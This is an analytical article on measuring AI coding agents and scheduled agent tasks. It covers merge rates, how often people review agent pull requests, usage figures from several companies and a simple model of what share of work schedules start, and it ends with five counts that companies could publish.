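Merge rates depend partly on when an agent opens a pull request. In 2025, Copilot could open a draft pull request before it had finished the work, while Codex opened one only after a person approved the work. Work that a developer rejected in the Codex app therefore didn't lower Codex's merge rate, but a rejected Copilot draft counted as a failure.

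This probably also explains why Codex pull requests merge so quickly. Popescu and colleagues found that the median time to merge was half a minute for Codex pull requests, compared with about 24 minutes for human ones. Hardly anyone can review a substantial change in 30 seconds, but the developer may have read it in Codex first.

Researchers can also get different results for the same agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives Copilot an acceptance rate of 45 percent, not 68 percent, and puts Cursor and Claude Code at 67 and 66 percent. Some of the difference could come from how researchers treat pull requests that are still open, because leaving them out raises the rate. Merge rates also change quickly. Cursor's rose from 66.4 percent in June to 72.7 percent in the eight weeks ending in mid-October.

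### Who reviews the changes

Amplifying counts a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author left a review on GitHub. When Claude Code opens a pull request under a developer's name, that developer is the author, so even if they read every line before merging, that doesn't count as a review. Copilot opens pull requests from its own account, so the developer who requested the work can count as the reviewer. This rule favours Copilot over Claude Code. But Devin also has its own account and its review rate is low, so some of the differences probably reflect how people use the agents.

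The samples are small. Amplifying took 120 merged pull requests per agent, but only 230 in its overall sample came from significant repositories. If six agents contributed equally, each would have about 38, and a review rate of 40 percent would have a margin of error of roughly 16 points. The gap between Cursor and Claude Code is too large for the small samples to explain, but the order of Devin, Codex, Jules and Claude Code could easily be due to chance.

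Overall, people reviewed 55.7 percent of the pull requests in that sample. In a later sample of 268, from July 30 to August 28, the share was 44 percent. Amplifying's November and December editions repeat the claim that "most merged agent work still passes a human", although by their own figure most of it didn't get a human review on GitHub.

Jellyfish's data from companies doesn't necessarily contradict this. At the median company, only 0.7 percent of merged pull requests had reviews from AI tools and none from a person, but this measure covers human-written changes as well as agents' work. It also leaves out pull requests with no review at all, so the share merged without human review could be much higher.

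### What a pull request can show about the user

A cloud agent's pull request shows that the work happened on a remote machine, but not that the user was away, since they could have followed the whole run in a browser. Some pull requests even suggest that the user was present. In 2025, a Codex pull request usually meant that someone had come back, looked at the result and chosen to open the pull request.

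A pull request is also weak evidence of what started the run. Popescu and colleagues found that about half of Copilot's pull requests linked to an issue, which fits the usual practice of a developer assigning Copilot a bug. But the link doesn't show whether the developer stayed to watch or left. A Claude Code routine that runs at 2 a.m. and a cloud session the developer starts after lunch can both produce a pull request under the developer's name.

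Pull request counts miss many scheduled runs. A nightly check that finds no bugs changes no code, and a routine that sorts bug reports may only edit tickets.

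## How often scheduled tasks run

Many scheduled runs leave no public trace, so only the companies that host them can count them properly. Cursor has come closest to publishing such a count. OpenAI and Anthropic have released much more usage data, but the main text of their large studies doesn't include the number of people with an active scheduled task, the number of runs those tasks produce, or the share of traffic that comes from triggers. Google, Microsoft and Perplexity's help pages explain scheduling and list its limits and costs, but not its usage.

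### Cursor's "hundreds of automations per hour"

When Cursor launched Automations in March 2026, it estimated that the system ran hundreds of automations an hour, according to TechBriefly's *Cursor launches Automations to trigger AI coding agents* (2026). At that rate, it would run about 5,000 to 24,000 a day.

TechBriefly doesn't make clear whose automations these were. ChatAI's *Cursor Unveils Automations to Manage Always-On Coding Agents* reports that Cursor was running them on its own codebase. This seems likely, because customers had only just received the feature and Cursor had been running automated agents on its own code for several weeks. If so, the figure covers only Cursor's own use and is almost no guide to how often its customers run automations.

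The estimate also combines clock-based and event-based runs. One of Cursor's examples is a weekly summary of code changes. A company would need tens of thousands of these summaries to reach hundreds of runs an hour, so most of the total must come from automations that run far more often, probably in response to code changes. It is unclear whether Cursor included Bugbot's automatic reviews.

Cursor probably has better numbers, since its data on "human cloud agents" suggests it can tell these conversations from automated ones. Its usage page lists "the shift to automation" as one of the five themes of its spring report on developers' habits, but gives no count of automated runs.

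### Heartbeat checks on Anthropic's API

Anthropic's sample of nearly a million API tool calls includes a group in which agents checked the health and status of computer systems during a "heartbeat". These calls almost certainly came from triggers. Claude rated calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk, and this group averaged 8.0 and 1.1, which suggests that the agents were working independently on something where a mistake would do almost no harm.

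Anthropic lists two groups of agents that do the same kinds of work as scheduled assistants. Agents that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy, and agents that watched email for urgent business messages averaged 7.5. Both averaged 1.7 for risk. The email monitors may not run on a schedule, though, because an incoming message could also start them.

These groups show that such runs exist, but not how common they are, because Anthropic chose them for their high autonomy scores and doesn't give their size. It excluded groups with too few calls or customers, so more than one company probably runs heartbeat checks.

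Even the number of heartbeat tool calls would be hard to convert into runs. A check every five minutes runs 288 times a day, but each run may need only one or two tool calls, far fewer than a long coding job. The heartbeat group could therefore account for a much smaller share of tool calls than of runs.

### The 7 a.m. news peak

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, includes hourly data for the first time. Requests for news peak at 7 a.m. local time. Some of these could be scheduled morning briefings, since the data combine ordinary chats with sessions in Claude Cowork, which has a scheduling feature. Anthropic doesn't separate scheduled requests from typed ones.

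Other patterns in the data clearly come from people. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m., presumably from people who can't sleep. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. People also read the news over breakfast, which could explain the 7 a.m. peak without any scheduled tasks.

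Anthropic could test this with data it probably already has. Many people get up later on Saturdays, so a peak caused by people should come later on weekends, while daily tasks set for 7 a.m. would still run at 7. Scheduled requests should also cluster within a few minutes of the chosen time and repeat the same wording every day, but hourly totals don't show either pattern. Some tasks scheduled for 7 a.m. might appear later in the data, because Cowork originally delayed a task if the user's computer was asleep.

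Schedules might also affect another figure in the index. When people produce a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people delegate more in Claude Code, which is probably right. But a publishing job that runs every morning from a saved prompt would look much the same if Anthropic's system counted that prompt as human.

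### Pull requests at the weekend

Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, which tracks pull requests with an agent's mark on public GitHub, reports that weekend volume in October 2026 was only 2.1 percent below weekday volume. Similar volume on weekends and weekdays might suggest that schedules start much of the agents' work, since people do less office work at weekends and a nightly task can run all week.

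Schedules alone do not explain such a small drop well. Suppose people start 40 percent fewer agent runs at weekends, trigger-started runs stay constant, and both kinds of run are equally likely to lead to a pull request. Triggers would then have to account for about 95 percent of weekday pull requests for the total to fall by only 2.1 percent. Even if people started only 10 percent fewer runs, triggers would have to account for 79 percent.

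Neither share is plausible when so many developers still launch agents by hand. It is much more likely that people use coding agents on public projects nearly as much at weekends as during the week. Many public repositories are personal projects, and Anthropic found that weekend use of Claude Code shifts away from work such as backend architecture towards games, trading and designing AI agents. Amplifying's data may well include many scheduled runs too, but we can't tell how many from the weekend figure.

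### Skills in Codex

The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4 percent on March 1, 2026 to 26.6 percent on June 11. Johnston and colleagues treat this as a sign that people are turning one-off requests into "reusable routines", but the figure does not measure scheduling.

A skill has no trigger, so a user with a skill for writing the weekly sales report may still start it by hand every Friday. The count also includes skills that come with Codex, such as image generation. Someone who used one of those once in the week counts the same as someone who used a custom skill every day. Some scheduled tasks, such as checking whether a parcel has arrived, may not need a skill.

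Still, the rise is some evidence, though weak, that more people are equipped to schedule work. Johnston and colleagues attribute much of it to custom skills and to plugins (packages that can combine skills with connections to other apps), and they give recurring reports as one use of custom skills. Someone who has written instructions for preparing a report has already done the hardest part of scheduling it.

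OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 19 percent of weekly users at the tenth of firms that use AI most intensively use skills, compared with 3 percent at typical firms. These figures are lower than the 30.4 percent that Johnston and colleagues found among Codex users on business plans, probably because *Enterprise signals* includes employees who only use ChatGPT to chat. OpenAI also says that agents need "persistence", and names goals and loops as features that provide it. It doesn't give a usage rate for those features, which would be more relevant here than the rate for skills.

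### Sessions in Claude Cowork

Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) analysed 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organisations between May 11 and 31. The largest category, at 33.4 percent, was business processes and operations, which includes collecting scattered updates into one report and reconciling spreadsheets. Content creation and copywriting followed at 16.4 percent, then software development at 8.7 percent. Meeting intelligence made up 1.8 percent.

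Much of this work would suit a schedule. For example, Cowork could prepare a team's status report every Monday before anyone arrives. But Anthropic sorted the sessions by kind of work, not by what started them, so a report that a manager requested would be in the same category as one that a schedule produced.

The sample can't show how much people use Cowork either, because Anthropic capped the number of sessions it collected per hour. The 1.2 million sessions average about 2,400 an hour over the three weeks, but that mostly reflects the cap.

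The limit would distort the share of scheduled sessions even if Anthropic had labelled them. Suppose Anthropic keeps at most 2,000 sessions an hour. In a quiet hour with 2,000 sessions, 1,000 of them scheduled, it keeps them all. In a busy hour with 20,000 sessions, 2,000 of them scheduled, it keeps one in ten. Across the two hours, scheduled sessions make up about 14 percent of all sessions but 30 percent of the sample. Anthropic could correct for this by giving sessions from busy hours more weight, if it knew how many sessions each hour had before the limit was applied.

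Account totals are even less informative. Someone who signs up for an always-on agent such as Meta's Muse and never gives it a task counts the same as someone whose agent runs hundreds of times a week. The totals also don't show whether anyone is there when the agents run.

### How a few users can produce a large share of runs

Knowing how many people schedule tasks wouldn't be enough to estimate how much work those tasks produce. Let u be the share of users who have scheduled tasks, r the average number of runs each of those users' tasks produces per day, and m the average number of messages per day across all users. For every user of the product, there are then ur scheduled runs and m messages a day. If each message starts one piece of work, the scheduled share of all work is:

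ur / (ur + m)

The table uses invented inputs, in which 2 percent of users have tasks and the average user sends five messages a day.

| Tasks per scheduling user | Runs a day (r) | Scheduled share of all work |
|---|---|---|
| One daily task | 1 | 0.4% |
| One hourly task | 24 | 8.8% |
| Five hourly tasks | 120 | 32% |

The share of users is the same in every row, but the share of work that is scheduled rises about eightyfold. The last row is within the limits that OpenAI's *Tasks in ChatGPT* gives for Plus subscribers.

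We also can't infer how many users schedule tasks from the share of work that schedules start. If a company announced that schedules started 8.8 percent of its work, that share could come from 2 percent of its users having one hourly task each, or from 48 percent having one daily task each.

An average for r can also hide a very uneven distribution. Suppose that 95 percent of the people with tasks have one run a day, and the other 5 percent have 15 hourly tasks, or 360 runs a day. The average is then about 19 runs a day, although no one has close to 19. The heavy users make up one in a thousand of all users and produce 95 percent of the scheduled runs. Real use may be less extreme, but AI use tends to be concentrated. At Cursor, the most engaged tenth of users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks.

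The formula assumes that a scheduled run and a typed message involve equal work, but they often differ. A morning briefing may require reading dozens of emails, while many chat messages need only a short answer. If each scheduled run used ten times as many tokens as a message, one daily run for 2 percent of users would account for 3.8 percent of tokens, compared with 0.4 percent of work under the formula. A company could truthfully report very different shares depending on whether it counted users, runs or tokens.

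### What companies would need to publish

Most of these questions could be answered with five counts: active tasks, runs, results opened, actions taken, and tasks still running after their users became inactive. Companies should already have much of this data. For example, OpenAI includes scheduled tasks in its Compliance API, which lets Enterprise customers retrieve records from their own workspaces.

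A count of active tasks should include the number of people who have them, a breakdown by type of trigger, and a split between tasks that users requested and tasks that a company created, such as ChatGPT's weekly finance update. Paused tasks belong in a separate count.

Runs should be counted separately from active tasks because tasks differ so much in how often they run. If a product had 900 daily briefings and 100 hourly monitors, the monitors would be only 10 percent of the tasks but would produce 2,400 of the 3,300 daily runs, or 73 percent. The count should include runs that found nothing, since they still used the model and the user's connected accounts. It would also help to know how many runs a person started by pressing "Run now".

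The number of results users open would help show whether they still want the work. A company should divide it by the number of results delivered, not by the number of runs. If a parcel monitor checks 72 times and sends one alert, which the user opens, the opening rate is 100 percent, whereas dividing by runs would give 1.4 percent.

Counting actions is a better way than counting runs to measure what tasks change while nobody is watching, because ten runs that email customers matter more than a thousand that only read a calendar. Companies could report how many runs sent a message, changed a file or opened a pull request, and how many of those actions a person approved at the time. They should count separately the approvals that users gave weeks earlier by choosing "always allow".

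The last count would be the most direct measure of how often a task outlasts its user's interest. A company could report how many tasks were still running 30 days after their owners last used the product, and how many runs and actions those tasks had produced since then. It would have to define "used" carefully, because someone who reads a briefing by email every morning may not have opened the app for months.
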